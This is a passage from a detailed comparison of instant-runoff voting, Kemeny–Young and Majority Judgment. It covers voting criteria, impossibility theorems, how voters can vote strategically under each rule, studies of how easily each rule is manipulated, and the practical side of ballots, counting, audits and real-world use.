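IRV has this property because it doesn't count a voter's second choice until their first is eliminated, whereas Kemeny–Young uses the whole ballot at once. Suppose 48 voters rank only X, 20 rank Y, X, Z and 32 rank Z, Y, X, with unranked candidates counting below ranked ones. Y beats X by 52 to 48, X beats Z by 68 to 32 and Z beats Y by 32 to 20. Kemeny–Young resolves this cycle by reversing the majority with the smallest margin, Y over X, so X wins. If the 48 now add Y as their second choice, Y beats Z by 68 to 32 and becomes the Condorcet winner,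 so Kemeny–Young elects Y instead of X, their first choice.

A graded ballot has no "later" choices, but under Majority Judgment, giving another candidate more than the lowest grade can still hurt a voter's favourite. In the election of 100 voters, Cleo's 25 supporters all graded Ben Good or better, and he won. If they had graded only Cleo and left the others blank, Ben and Ada would each have had a majority grade of Reject, and Cleo would have won with Fair.

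Later-no-harm has a price. Protecting first choices in this way is also what makes IRV ignore the 75 voters who ranked Cleo second.

### Why no rule passes everything

Some of these criteria conflict, so no rule could meet them all. The best-known proof of such a conflict is Kenneth Arrow's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* lists four conditions for a rule that turns individual preferences into a group preference:

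- The rule works for any set of coherent preferences.
- If everyone prefers one candidate to another, so does the group.
- No single voter's strict preferences always decide the result.
- The group's comparison of two candidates depends only on how voters compare those two.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four when there are three or more candidates. Laraki restates the theorem in terms of winners, saying that removing a loser can change the winner under any rule that uses rankings, treats voters equally and respects unanimity. At least for rules that decide two-candidate elections by majority, this happens because of cycles. If X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, then whoever wins, one of the losers can withdraw and leave the winner facing someone who beats them. The theorem does not cover Majority Judgment, because its ballots are not rankings.

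In 1988 Hervé Moulin proved that the no-show paradox can occur under every Condorcet rule when there are four or more candidates. The argument can start with the 15 voters from the participation example and the assumption that, under some Condorcet rule, voting never gives anyone a worse result than abstaining.

1. The rule cannot elect d. If it did, four new voters ranking d, a, b, c would make a the Condorcet winner and lose the election for their favourite.
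2. It cannot elect b or c either. Six new voters who ranked that candidate first and d second would make d the Condorcet winner. So the rule must elect a.
3. Now add four voters who rank c, a, b, d. Since a was winning without them, the new winner must be a or c, or they would have done better to stay at home.
4. The new winner cannot be c, because four more voters ranking c first and b second would make b the Condorcet winner. Nor can it be a, because six more voters ranking a first and c second would make c the Condorcet winner.

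No candidate is left, so such a rule cannot exist. This argument uses up to 25 voters. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016) reduces the number to 12 and shows that with four candidates and 11 voters, some Condorcet rule avoids the paradox.

Condorcet rules cannot satisfy later-no-harm either if voters may leave candidates off their ballots, because adding a second choice can sometimes hurt a voter's first choice. Suppose ten voters rank A, B, C, ten rank B, C, A and ten rank C, A, B, while 33 others mark only one name, 11 for each candidate. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by ten votes. If the rule elects A, the 11 who marked only A can add C as a second choice. C then beats B by one vote and still beats A by ten, so C is the Condorcet winner and the rule must elect C. By symmetry, the same can happen if the rule elects B or C.

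### How much each failure matters

Darlington cites a review of 18 voting rules and 16 criteria in which every rule failed at least six criteria. People therefore have to decide which failures they can accept. Counting passes in the table is a poor way to decide, because several failures can have the same cause. In the election of 100 voters, IRV doesn't elect the Condorcet winner, Ben's presence changes the result, and some of his supporters would get a better result by not voting. All three happen because IRV eliminates Cleo before Ben.

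Kemeny–Young's five failures all occur only with a cycle or an exact tie, before or after the change in question. For instance, a Condorcet winner remains the Condorcet winner when a loser withdraws. Public elections seldom lack a Condorcet winner, so these failures should be very rare there, though they could matter more in clubs and committees.

IRV can fail even when there is a Condorcet winner, though this is also uncommon. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) cites a study that found a spoiler in two of 170 American elections. It also reports that monotonicity and participation failures occurred, but rarely, in 1,079 multi-seat Scottish elections. Delemazure recounted similar Scottish ballots as if each election had a single winner. Removing some losing candidate would have changed the winner in 32% of the elections under plurality, 7% under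 IRV and 2% under ranked pairs, a Condorcet rule that Tideman devised. Delemazure did not test Kemeny–Young, but it can differ from ranked pairs only when there is no Condorcet winner. The Scottish figures may not apply elsewhere, since Delemazure used only ballots that ranked every candidate, often a small minority.

The harm from failing a criterion also varies. A consistency failure concerns how the ballots might have been divided and gives nobody a worse result, so even the 24.8% that McCune and Wilson found for IRV is not very worrying. A spoiler or a no-show paradox is more serious because identifiable voters end up with a candidate they like less. Darlington considers monotonicity especially important because losing candidates could use a failure to challenge the result, and perhaps to undermine confidence in elections generally.

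Laraki dismisses the no-show paradox as unimportant in practice, saying it is less likely under Majority Judgment than a tie is under plurality. This is plausible for one voter, whose ballot can cause the paradox only if the result is within about a vote of changing. But the same is true of one voter under IRV, so the comparison gives no reason to prefer Majority Judgment. The paradox is also more likely to affect a large group than a single person. In Alaska, thousands of Palin's supporters would have had to stay at home together to cause it. A fair comparison of the rules would require knowing how often groups of that size could do better by not voting, and there have been too few large Majority Judgment elections to tell.

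Laraki also thinks it unfair to criticise Majority Judgment for failing both participation and the Condorcet criterion, since Moulin showed that the two are incompatible. But a rule can still meet one of them. Kemeny–Young meets the Condorcet criterion, and electing the candidate with the highest average grade satisfies participation. Laraki's stronger argument is that averages are too easy to manipulate, which would justify accepting an occasional no-show paradox.

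## How each rule stands up to strategic voting

A strategic voter marks a ballot that differs from their real opinion in order to get a better result. Under plurality voting, for example, a Nader supporter in Florida could have voted for Gore to keep Bush out. IRV, Kemeny–Young and Majority Judgment each remove some of the reasons for voting this way, but none removes them all. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that if three or more candidates can win and chance plays no part, a voter can sometimes gain from an insincere ballot under every rule except a dictatorship, in which one particular voter always decides the result. Gibbard's version of the theorem covers ballots of any kind, including the grades used in Majority Judgment.

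Any rule that always elects a candidate whom more than half the voters rank first, as IRV and Kemeny–Young do, can reward strategic voting. Take the cycle in which one voter ranks A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, and suppose a tie-break elects A. The second voter, who likes A least, could rank C first, which would give C two of the three first choices and the win. If the tie-break had elected B or C instead, one of the other voters could have gained in the same way.

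The theorem leaves open how often such chances arise and how many voters have to act together.

### Compromise and its opposite under IRV

In the 100-voter election, IRV elects Ada, whom Ben's 35 supporters like least. If six of them put Cleo first, the first count becomes 40 for Ada, 31 for Cleo and 29 for Ben. Ben is eliminated, his ballots pass to Cleo, and she beats Ada by 60 to 40. The six compromise by giving up their favourite to get their second choice instead of their last. They risk almost nothing, because Ben would lose a final round against either rival. Palin's supporters in Alaska could have done the same but did not. Later-no-harm does not remove this incentive, because it protects a first choice only from the choices ranked below it.

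Strategic voting can undo any centre squeeze under IRV. When IRV passes over a Condorcet winner, a majority prefers that candidate to whoever won, and this majority could have elected the candidate by ranking them first. By Condorcet's standard, the strategy improves the result. But voters have to know before the election that their favourite is about to squeeze out the Condorcet winner.

Ada's supporters could fight back by having three of their number rank Ben first. The count would then be 37 for Ada, 32 for Ben and 31 for Cleo, so Cleo would be eliminated and Ada would beat Ben by 52 to 48. The three would have helped Ada by ranking her lower, which is possible only because IRV is not monotonic. The tactic is dangerous because, although three or four voters are enough, five would produce a tie in the final round and six would elect Ben, their last choice.

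### Burying under Kemeny–Young

Kemeny–Young is more exposed to burying, in which voters rank a strong rival lower than they sincerely would. Here is another invented election with 100 voters:

| Voters | Sincere ranking |
|---|---|
| 45 | A, C, B |
| 31 | C, A, B |
| 20 | B, C, A |
| 4 | B, A, C |

C is the Condorcet winner and beats A narrowly and B by a wide margin. Now suppose 28 of the 45 voters in the first group rank C last, below B.

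| Contest | Sincere ballots | After 28 voters bury C |
|---|---|---|
| C against A | 51 to 49 | 51 to 49 |
| A against B | 76 to 24 | 76 to 24 |
| C against B | 76 to 24 | 48 to 52 |

The 28 voters already rank A above C, so they cannot improve A's result against C, but they can make C lose to B, which creates a cycle. Kemeny–Young overrules the weakest majority in the cycle, C's two-vote win over A, and elects A. If only 27 voters had done this, A and C would have tied.

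On the sincere ballots, IRV also elects C. B is eliminated first with 24 votes, and C then beats A by 51 to 49. Burying C has no effect here because A stays in the race to the end, so officials never look at the second choices of A's supporters. IRV is still vulnerable to the other tactic. If eight of A's 45 supporters ranked B first, the count would be 37 for A, 32 for B and 31 for C, so C would be eliminated and A would beat B by 68 to 32. This takes fewer people than burying, but they have to rank their last choice first, and roughly the right number of them must do it. If 14 did so, A would tie with C for last place, and if 15 did, A would be eliminated.

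Other voters can respond to burying if they expect it. If two of the 20 who rank B, C, A moved C to the top, C would tie with B and win again. Retaliation is riskier. If C's 31 supporters buried A below B in return, B would beat A by 55 to 45 and C by 52 to 48, and would win even though 76 of the 100 voters like B least.

Burying can also fail when other voters don't respond to it. In the election with Ada, Ben and Cleo, Kemeny–Young elects Cleo. If all 40 of Ada's supporters ranked Cleo last, Ben would beat Cleo by 75 to 25. The weakest majority in the resulting cycle would be Ada's over Ben, by 55 to 45, so Ben, the last choice of Ada's supporters, would win. Fewer buriers would not help, because Cleo still wins with up to 19 and Ben wins with 21 or more. Ben's supporters can't gain either, because burying Cleo would only elect Ada. So nobody can gain by voting strategically in this election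 under Kemeny–Young, although six voters could change the result under IRV.

Darlington tested how often burying misfires under minimax, a Condorcet rule that elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest. Minimax always agrees with Kemeny–Young when there are three candidates, but these simulated elections had five, with 1,000 voters each. In each of 100,000 elections, everyone who preferred the main challenger to the Condorcet winner ranked the Condorcet winner last. The Condorcet winner lost 65,861 times, 32,725 to the challenger and 33,136 to a third candidate. Darlington concludes that voters would have no real incentive to try burying. That seems too optimistic, because the tactic worked in nearly a third of the elections even though the simulated voters used it every time, whatever their chances. A campaign with good polling could save it for elections where it looked likely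 to work.

Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015) point out in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* that successful burying is likely to lower voters' total satisfaction with the winner, whereas a compromise may raise or lower it. They add that nobody understands the long-run effects of burying well, because plurality, runoffs and IRV give voters no reason to do it.

### Manipulating the whole ranking

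Under Kemeny–Young, voters might also try to improve the ranking as a whole. Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, calls a rule strategyproof if no voter can ever bring the result closer to their true ranking, measured by Kendall tau distance, by submitting a false one.

Lederer proves that no strategyproof rule both treats all voters alike and puts x above y whenever every voter does, in either of these cases:

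- there are at least five candidates and an even number of voters;
- there are four candidates and the number of voters is a multiple of four.

The restrictions on the number of voters are partly necessary, because some rules meet all the conditions with four candidates and three or five voters. For odd numbers of voters and at least five candidates, Lederer gets a similar result by also requiring the rule to respect any preference that all but one of the voters share.

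Lederer proved the two smallest cases by computer, and a short argument extends them to larger ones. Two voters can rank five candidates in 14,400 ways, and the rule must assign one of 120 rankings to each. Lederer wrote the conditions as a logical formula with more than 59 million clauses, and a solver showed in under a minute that no rule satisfies it. The shortest human-readable version of the proof is more than 20 pages long, so Lederer also had the theorem checked in the proof assistant Isabelle.

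Whether the number of voters is odd or even matters less for Kemeny–Young. A second theorem covers every rule that, like Kemeny–Young, returns the ranking given by the pairwise majorities whenever they form one. No such rule is strategyproof with four or more candidates and nine or more voters, except possibly when there are 10, 12, 14 or 16 voters.

In Lederer's example of a manipulation, five voters rank four candidates abcd, cdab, dbac, bcda and adcb. The Kemeny–Young ranking is dabc, which disagrees with the fourth voter on four of the six pairs. If that voter swaps b and c, the ranking cdab can win instead, and it disagrees with the voter's true ranking on only three pairs. But two other rankings tie with it, so the manipulation works only if the tie-break favours c.

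With three candidates, Kemeny–Young is strategyproof in Lederer's sense, given a suitable tie-break. The burying example is consistent with this. The 28 voters who ranked A, C, B got A elected instead of C, but they did not bring the whole result any closer to their own ranking. The sincere result, C, A, B, disagreed with them only about A and C, and the manipulated result, A, B, C, disagreed with them only about B and C. Lederer's measure counts each as one disagreement, with no extra weight for the pair that decides first place. In an election for a single office, most voters care only about first place, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is the relevant one.

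Lederer also measures how much a voter could gain from manipulation in the worst case. The incentive ratio is the number of pairs of candidates on which the result agrees with the voter after a manipulation, divided by the number after an honest vote. For Kemeny–Young with m candidates, where m is at least four, the largest possible ratio is between m(m − 1)/2 − m and m(m − 1)/2. This is between 2 and 6 with four candidates, and between 35 and 45 with ten. With a ratio of 35, a voter who agrees with the result on one pair after voting honestly could agree with it on 35 pairs by lying.

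These are extreme cases, and Kemeny–Young has some protection. A voter whose ranking is the exact reverse of the result can't improve it. Under Borda's rule such a voter sometimes can, so the ratio for Borda's rule has no limit. Lederer also cites a proof by Bossert and Sprumont that a voter who casts a false ballot under Kemeny–Young can't bring the result into agreement with them on more pairs without losing at least one pair that an honest ballot would have secured.

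### Exaggeration under Majority Judgment

Because a median does not depend on how far each grade is from the middle, only voters who grade a candidate at or above the majority grade can lower it, and only voters who grade the candidate at or below it can raise it. For example, Ada's 40 supporters have already graded Ben "Reject", so they cannot lower his majority grade further.

Laraki claims that Majority Judgment resists manipulation best. Judged sports often drop the few highest and lowest marks before adding up the rest, to limit the influence of a biased judge. Laraki says Majority Judgment takes this idea to its limit, discarding equal numbers of high and low grades until only enough remain to tell the candidates apart. Tideman agrees that voters can change the outcome much less often than if grades were averaged, so they are less tempted to try.

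But this protects each candidate's grade separately, and an election compares the candidates' grades. Voters who cannot lower a rival's grade any further may still be able to raise their favourite's. Ada's supporters gave her only Fair. If 36 of them raised that to Very Good, she would have 51 grades of Very Good or better, counting the 15 she already had, and would beat Ben by Very Good to Good. If they raised her only to Good, she would tie with Ben and lose the tie-break, because 49 voters would still have graded her lower than Good.

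Cleo's supporters can instead lower Ben's majority grade, because they graded him Good. If ten of the 25 changed that to Reject, only 50 voters would still grade him Good or better. Nobody graded him Fair or Poor, so his majority grade would fall to Reject, and Cleo would win. If both groups acted, Ada would win, and Cleo's supporters could stop her only by marking her down as well.

That gives everyone a reason to use the ends of the scale. If all 100 voters graded their favourite Excellent and the other two Reject, every candidate would have a majority grade of Reject. The tie-break would then elect the candidate with the most grades above Reject, which is Ada, the plurality winner, with 40. Unlike burying under Kemeny–Young, raising one's favourite to the top grade can never backfire, because Majority Judgment is monotonic.

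### Can a few voters overturn a landslide?

Darlington argues that it takes very few insincere voters to change the result under Majority Judgment. In the main example, 999 voters are spread along a line in a bell curve. Candidate A stands exactly in the middle and B a little to one side, so 551 voters are closer to A and 448 to B. Each voter's rating of a candidate is 10 minus the distance between the two. With sincere ratings, A wins by majority rule, highest median and highest average.

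Darlington then has B's most extreme supporters switch, one at a time, to giving B the highest rating in use and A the lowest. B's median passes A's after 14 of them, or 1.4% of all voters, have switched. With averages instead of medians, it takes nine. With medians, it still takes 14 if six grades replace the fine scale. Under majority rule, the same voters could not have changed the result, since they already preferred B.

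The example also shows which voters can move a median. Of B's 448 supporters, the 198 nearest the centre rate both candidates above their medians, so they can lower A's median but can't raise B's. The 170 furthest out rate both below, so they can raise B's median but can't lower A's. The 80 in between already rate A below its median and B above its median, so they can't change either in B's favour.

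But "landslide" is misleading. A is 103 votes ahead in preferences, but the two medians are almost equal. With Darlington's positions, A's median is about 9.33 and B's is about 9.30, on ratings that run from roughly 6.6 to 10. This is a very close election by Majority Judgment's standard, and a few voters can tip a close election under any rule. Darlington does show that a candidate with a large lead in preferences may have only a tiny lead in grades. A candidate who is comfortably ahead in ordinary polls could then lose because a small organised group voted strategically, and supporters would find that hard to accept.

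Darlington also expects campaigns to push voters towards extreme grades. If a voter rates both candidates above both medians, or both below, swapping the two ratings would not change the winner. In simulations with 10,000 voters and 100,000 pairs of candidates, about 40% of voters were in this position on average, and nearly 99% when the candidates were very similar. A campaign worker could truthfully tell these voters that their preference might not count unless they used the top and bottom grades. Darlington thinks everyone would eventually vote this way, which would restore majority rule in a two-candidate race but create a good deal of cynicism.

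Experience so far gives a little evidence against this prediction. About 400,000 people took part in the Primaire Populaire, a French left-wing primary held under Majority Judgment in January 2022, and Laraki reports that they used the whole grading scale. But this was one election under an unfamiliar rule, and Darlington's argument is about what voters and parties learn over several elections.

### How often manipulation is possible

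Green-Armytage and colleagues compared 54 voting rules on the same elections. Their main source was the Politbarometer, the German survey that Song also used. From 610 surveys between 1977 and 2008, they took every set of three politicians, which gave 126,637 elections. For each rule and election, they checked whether the voters who preferred some losing candidate to the winner could have elected that candidate by changing their ballots in any way, while everyone else voted sincerely. A rule's resistance is the share of elections in which this was impossible.

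| Rule | Resistance |
|---|---|
| IRV | 98.0% |
| Condorcet–Hare | 98.0% |
| Minimax, equivalent here to Kemeny–Young | 84.6% |
| Plurality | 77.5% |
| Approval voting | 71.9% |
| Borda's rule | 62.3% |
| Highest average rating | 18.1% |

Voters could have manipulated IRV in about one election in 50 and Kemeny–Young in about one in six or seven. American survey data and two of the four mathematical models produced very similar resistance scores, so the pattern is not specific to the data on German politicians. The other two models gave more unusual results, but Green-Armytage and colleagues consider those models less realistic.

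The figures measure how often manipulation is possible. An election counts as vulnerable even if the manipulators would need to know every other ballot and act together in large numbers without anyone responding. A resistance of 84.6% therefore does not mean that strategists would manipulate the other 15.4% of elections. Green-Armytage and colleagues say that how often manipulation happens is a much harder question, which they leave for later work.

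*Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, July 2026) extended the comparison to elections with up to 11 candidates. It used 11,215 elections drawn from Netflix users' ratings and 10,044 drawn from 162 real elections in FairVote's collection. In the Netflix set, voters could manipulate IRV in fewer than 12% of elections, whatever the number of candidates. With three candidates, Kemeny–Young, minimax and plurality were about equally vulnerable, a worse result for Kemeny–Young than in the German surveys. With more candidates, Kemeny–Young did better than plurality but worse than minimax. All the rules were harder to manipulate in the FairVote elections than in the Netflix ones, but their order was much the same. Many of the real voters had ranked only some candidates, and Durand completed their ballots at random, so the order of the rules is probably more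 reliable than the exact rates.

Durand explains the order with a simple model in which a certain share of voters hold the same ranking and everyone else's ranking is random. Each rule has a critical share. In a large electorate, manipulation is almost always possible below that share and almost never possible above it, so a rule with a lower critical share resists manipulation better.

| Rule | 3 candidates | 5 candidates | 10 candidates |
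|---|---|---|---|
| IRV | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minimax | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Kemeny–Young | 14.3% | 20.0% | 22.9% |
| Plurality | 14.3% | 23.1% | 28.6% |
| Borda's rule | 25.0% | 50.0% | 72.7% |

In a three-candidate Kemeny–Young election, let t be the share of voters who all rank the candidates A, B, C, with the rest spread evenly over the six possible rankings. A wins if everyone votes sincerely, but (1 − t)/2 of the voters prefer B to A. If they all bury A below C, only the voters who rank A first still support A against C, a share of t + (1 − t)/3. B wins if this share is smaller than the share who support B against A, because A then loses to C by more than B loses to A. The two shares are equal when t is one seventh, or 14.3%, which is the critical share.

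The same reasoning gives a check for real three-way races. Under Kemeny–Young, a Condorcet winner is safe from manipulation if more voters rank them first than prefer either rival to them. C fails this check in the burying example, with 31 first choices against the 49 voters who preferred A. A winner who fails the check may still be safe. Cleo fails it, with 25 first choices against the 40 voters who prefer Ada, but nobody could have manipulated her election.

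*Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (Durand, 2025) attributes IRV's resistance to strategic voting to a stronger kind of Condorcet winner. This candidate has more than half the first choices against any single rival, more than a third against any two, more than a quarter against any three, and so on. To elect another candidate, d, strategic voters must get this candidate eliminated while d is still in the race. But the voters who rank the strong candidate first among those remaining prefer that candidate to d, so they will not join in. Their votes alone put the candidate above that round's average, so the candidate cannot finish last. Such candidates are common, and they account for most of the real elections in which nobody could manipulate IRV.

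Neither comparative study includes Majority Judgment, so there is no figure for it to compare with the 98.0% and 84.6%. Laraki's article argues from how the median works and gives no measured rate. The German results support Laraki's low opinion of averages, whose resistance is 18.1%, although it rises to 70.3% if every voter starts by using the full scale. Approval voting, which is Majority Judgment with only two grades, reaches 71.9%. Six grades could do better or worse, and the claim that Majority Judgment is the most resistant method remains unproven until someone runs the same test with six grades.

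Condorcet–Hare elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one and uses IRV only when there is not. Green-Armytage and colleagues prove that with three candidates, voters can manipulate it in exactly the same elections as IRV, so a rule can always elect the Condorcet winner without being manipulable more often than IRV. Different voters may be able to manipulate each rule, though. In the election with Ada, Ben and Cleo, Condorcet–Hare elects Cleo, and Ben's supporters no longer need to compromise. But if 16 of Ada's 40 supporters buried Cleo below Ben, there would be no Condorcet winner, IRV would decide the election, and Ada would win.

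## Running a real election under each rule

Most of what officials know about ranked ballots comes from IRV. Kemeny–Young can use the same ballots and changes only how they are counted, while Majority Judgment needs both a new ballot and a new counting method.

### Ranking and grading

Laraki argues that grading is easier than ranking. By his rough calculation, ranking n candidates takes time proportional to n(n + 1)/2, while grading them takes time proportional to n. The ranking formula fits a voter who looks through the whole list for a first choice, then through the rest for a second, and so on. Ranking five candidates would take 15 steps and grading them would take five. With 12 candidates, ranking would take 78 steps and grading 12. These figures are estimates, not measured times, and they assume that voters rank everyone. Picking a top three from 12 candidates would take only 33 steps.

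Tideman agrees that grading is easier, and usually scores candidates first when asked to rank them. He suggests that voters could score the candidates and a computer could work out the rankings, provided there are at least as many possible scores as candidates. A Kemeny–Young election could therefore use a graded ballot. Tuynman and Mathieu prefer comparisons for polling, because people asked for marks out of ten use different standards (*Optimal Posterior E-values with Non-Convex Parameter Sets with Applications to Voting Systems*, 2026). Both views may be right, since a grade can be easy to give but hard to compare with someone else's.

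In Australia, where voters have to rank every candidate, parties hand out cards with a suggested order. Laraki thinks relatively few voters produce a thoughtful ranking of their own. In Senate elections, which can have up to 60 candidates, about 90% of voters tick the box for a party's list.

In Alaska's 2022 special election, where voters could rank as few candidates as they liked, nearly 30% of ballots ranked only one of the three. At Orsay, voters graded about 11.5 of the 12 candidates on average. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the Orsay voters had volunteered for an experiment and some Alaskans may have had no acceptable second choice.

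A long list of candidates also makes a ranked ballot harder to print. A full ranking grid needs 25 ovals for five candidates and 144 for 12, while a ballot with six grades needs 30 and 72. Some American jurisdictions limit the number of ranks because of their voting equipment. *Ballot usage analysis and design recommendations for RCV elections* (Otis, 2022) found that more ballots become inactive where voters cannot rank all the candidates. *The Instant Runoff Voting Patchwork* (2025) recommends removing these limits.

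### Mistakes

The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Deficiencies in recent research on ranked choice voting ballot error rates* describes three ways to mismark a ranked ballot: giving one candidate several ranks, skipping a rank, and giving several candidates the same rank. Giving two candidates the same rank can make an IRV ballot inactive, but Kemeny–Young's pairwise count can treat them as equal, and Majority Judgment allows equal grades. The main mistake on a graded ballot is giving one candidate two grades, but officials can still count the voter's other grades.

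Maloy and Ward (2021), in *The Impact of Input Rules and Ballot Options on Voting Error*, tested three kinds of ballot on more than 6,000 people in four American states. Just before the presidential primaries of March 2020, participants voted online in a mock presidential election with six or eight candidates. They were randomly assigned to mark one name, rank the candidates or grade them from A to F. People made more mistakes when ranking or grading than when marking one name, but they were no more likely to cast a void ballot, one that officials could not count at all.

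The difference was largest with eight candidates, when people mismarked ranked ballots about 11 percentage points more often than single-mark ones. This probably exaggerates the difficulty of ranking, because the survey software offered only six ranks and some participants may have put several candidates they disliked in sixth place. Graded ballots produced fewer extra mistakes than ranked ones. Maloy and Ward also classed a graded ballot as void if every candidate got the same grade, which would be a valid vote under Majority Judgment.

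In real elections, however, nearly one in 20 voters mismarked a ranked ballot, Stephen Pettigrew and Dylan Radley found, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Study*. Officials rejected 0.35% of ballots in the first round and 0.53% by the last, more than ten times the rate in races without rankings. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy disputes this research. The online experiment may have missed the difference because survey respondents take less care over a single-mark ballot than voters do. Even so, 0.53% is about one ballot in 190, and IRV loses far more votes when people stop ranking early.

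Errors also seem to fall with practice. Otis found that they were associated with a change of ballot style rather than with any particular style. In New York's 2021 primaries, the city's first with ranked ballots, voters in poorer and less educated districts had more ballots voided. *More Chances, Fewer Problems?* (2026) reports that voiding had fallen substantially by the 2025 Democratic mayoral primary, though a smaller gap linked to education remained. A city that introduces graded ballots will probably see its highest error rate in the first election too. At Orsay, 19 of the 1,752 experimental ballots (1.1%) were invalid, which is close to the usual rate in Ireland, where voters have ranked candidates for a century.

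### Do voters understand the count?

Voters can fill in a ballot correctly without knowing how officials will count it. Baujard, Brunetti and colleagues (2025), in *How People Understand Voting Rules*, tested both kinds of knowledge in a laboratory. They assigned preferences to the participants, paid them according to the results, and asked them about Majority Judgment and evaluative voting, which adds up numerical grades. Most participants knew how to fill in both ballots. Fewer understood how Majority Judgment combines the grades, and a sizeable group did not understand it at all.

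Participants in the experiment voted in the same way under both rules, although theory predicts fewer extreme grades under Majority Judgment than when officials add the grades up. The better they understood Majority Judgment, the more strategically they voted. This is evidence against Laraki's claim that the median discourages exaggeration, though real voters may be more sincere than people paid to get a result. If election officials explain the median well, more people may exaggerate, but a poor explanation gives the advantage to the few who work it out for themselves.

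The experiment did not include IRV or Kemeny–Young, so it cannot show whether voters would understand those counts any better.

### Adding up the precincts

Kemeny–Young and Majority Judgment need only a small grid of totals from each precinct. IRV needs more information, because nobody knows which second choices will matter until all the first choices have been counted. The accompanying table shows how many numbers a precinct would have to report if voters could rank as few candidates as they liked.

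| What the precinct reports | 5 candidates | 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise counts, for Kemeny–Young | 20 | 90 |
| Number of each of six grades, for Majority Judgment | 30 | 60 |
| First choices among every possible set of remaining candidates, for IRV | 75 | 5,110 |
| Number of ballots with each possible ranking, for IRV | 325 | 9,864,100 |

If every voter ranks every candidate, the pairwise table needs only half as many numbers, because subtracting the number of voters who prefer A to B from the total gives the number who prefer B to A. No precinct would fill in all of the nearly ten million rows for possible rankings, since it cannot have more different rankings than ballots. In practice, election offices that use IRV collect the ballots, or electronic records of them, in one place.

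The pairwise table cannot replace those records. Suppose that the 100 voters who chose among Ada, Ben and Cleo had voted like this:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 25 | Ada, Cleo, Ben |
| 20 | Ben, Cleo, Ada |
| 15 | Ben, Ada, Cleo |
| 30 | Cleo, Ada, Ben |
| 10 | Cleo, Ben, Ada |

The pairwise counts are the same as before, but Cleo now has 40 first choices, Ben 35 and Ada 25. Officials therefore eliminate Ada, and Cleo wins the IRV count instead of losing it.

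Precincts can also count IRV one round at a time. They report first choices, the central office tells them whom to eliminate, and they report the transfers. With five candidates, each precinct sends at most 14 numbers over four rounds. But a late batch of postal votes can reverse an early elimination and invalidate every later round. Late votes can change a pairwise or grade table too, but officials only have to add them to the existing totals.

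Scanners make all these tables easy to produce. IRV is easier to count by hand because officials can sort the ballots into piles and move only those of eliminated candidates. With five candidates, a full pairwise count requires checking ten pairs on each ballot, and a Majority Judgment count requires recording five grades.

### Recounts and audits

An audit has to check every comparison that could change the winner. Under IRV, these include the eliminations as well as the final round. In Alaska's 2022 special election, an audit would have had to check both Peltola's final-round lead of 5,240 votes over Palin and the 5,163-vote margin by which Palin had avoided elimination. Under Kemeny–Young, the same ballots would have elected Begich, and officials would have had to confirm his leads of 8,408 votes over Peltola and 37,599 over Palin.

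With five candidates and a Condorcet winner, auditors need to check only that candidate's four victories, because the other six pairs affect only the order of the losers. If there is a cycle, more pairs matter, but recomputing the ranking is still trivial with five candidates.

Close results are harder to recognise under Majority Judgment. In the 2012 French poll, seven changed grades could have put Bayrou ahead of François Hollande. The result depended on the gap between Hollande's own supporters and opponents, so a law that orders a recount when the top two candidates are a few votes apart would not cover it. A better law would order a recount when a small number of changed grades could produce a different winner.

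Publishing the ballots lets outsiders check any of the three counts, but complete rankings can threaten ballot secrecy. With ten candidates, someone buying votes could ask each seller to rank the lower candidates in a particular order, then look for that order in the published file. Long graded ballots have the same problem. Precinct totals of pairwise counts or grades reveal much less, although auditors still need to compare them with the paper ballots.

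### Announcing the winner

In the original election of 100 voters, an IRV office would announce that Ada beat Ben by 55 to 45 after Cleo's elimination. A Kemeny–Young office would announce that Cleo beat Ada by 60 to 40 and Ben by 65 to 35, and would not need to mention disagreements or rankings. A Majority Judgment office would announce that 60 voters graded Ben Good or better, and that no other candidate had a majority at that level.

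All three statements are short, but each leaves out something the losers' supporters could discover from the ballots. Cleo's supporters could point out that she would have beaten Ada, or that 65 voters preferred her to Ben. Some of Ben's supporters might complain that Cleo had won under Kemeny–Young even though 75 voters graded her Fair or Poor.

Cycles and ties are harder to explain. In Condorcet's example with 60 voters, b wins under Kemeny–Young although 33 voters prefer a to b. With three candidates, officials can say that the majorities contradicted one another, so the rule overrode the narrowest one. With more candidates, they would have to publish the winning ranking and its support. Majority Judgment needs its tie-break much more often, and officials would then have to explain why the size of one group of supporters or opponents decided the election.

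### Where people have used Majority Judgment

The Primaire Populaire, with about 400,000 participants, was probably the largest vote under Majority Judgment. According to Laraki, the winner had a majority grade of Very Good, two candidates had Good, three had Acceptable and one had Inadequate, so first place needed no tie-break. Emmanuel Macron's party, then called La République en Marche, adopted the method in 2020 and used it to elect 3,000 local representatives. The British Academy uses it to elect new fellows. About 100,000 people had used a free online program for running such votes by the time Laraki wrote. He reports great satisfaction with the party elections, but his source is the party's internal survey and he is one of the method's inventors.

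Much of this followed a campaign by the French association Mieux Voter. Ridel's *Majority Judgment* describes how the method became widely known in French politics after a few little-noticed experiments.

Paris has used Majority Judgment for participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on projects for the city to fund. Ville de Paris' *Le Jugement majoritaire, qu’est-ce que c’est ?* lists four grades: "J'adore" (I love it), "J'aime bien" (I like it), "Pourquoi pas ?" (why not?) and "Je ne suis pas convaincu.e" (I'm not convinced). The tie-break is simpler than Balinski and Laraki's. Among projects with the same majority grade, the one with more grades above that grade ranks first, regardless of how many fall below it.

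This can change the order. In the city's example, two projects have a majority grade of "J'aime bien", and the first, with 46% of grades above that, beats the second, with 45%. Suppose 48% graded the first project below "J'aime bien" and only 30% graded the second below it. The majority gauge would put the second project ahead, because the largest of these groups would be the 48% who graded the first project below "J'aime bien". Anyone comparing results under "Majority Judgment" should therefore check which version the organisers used.

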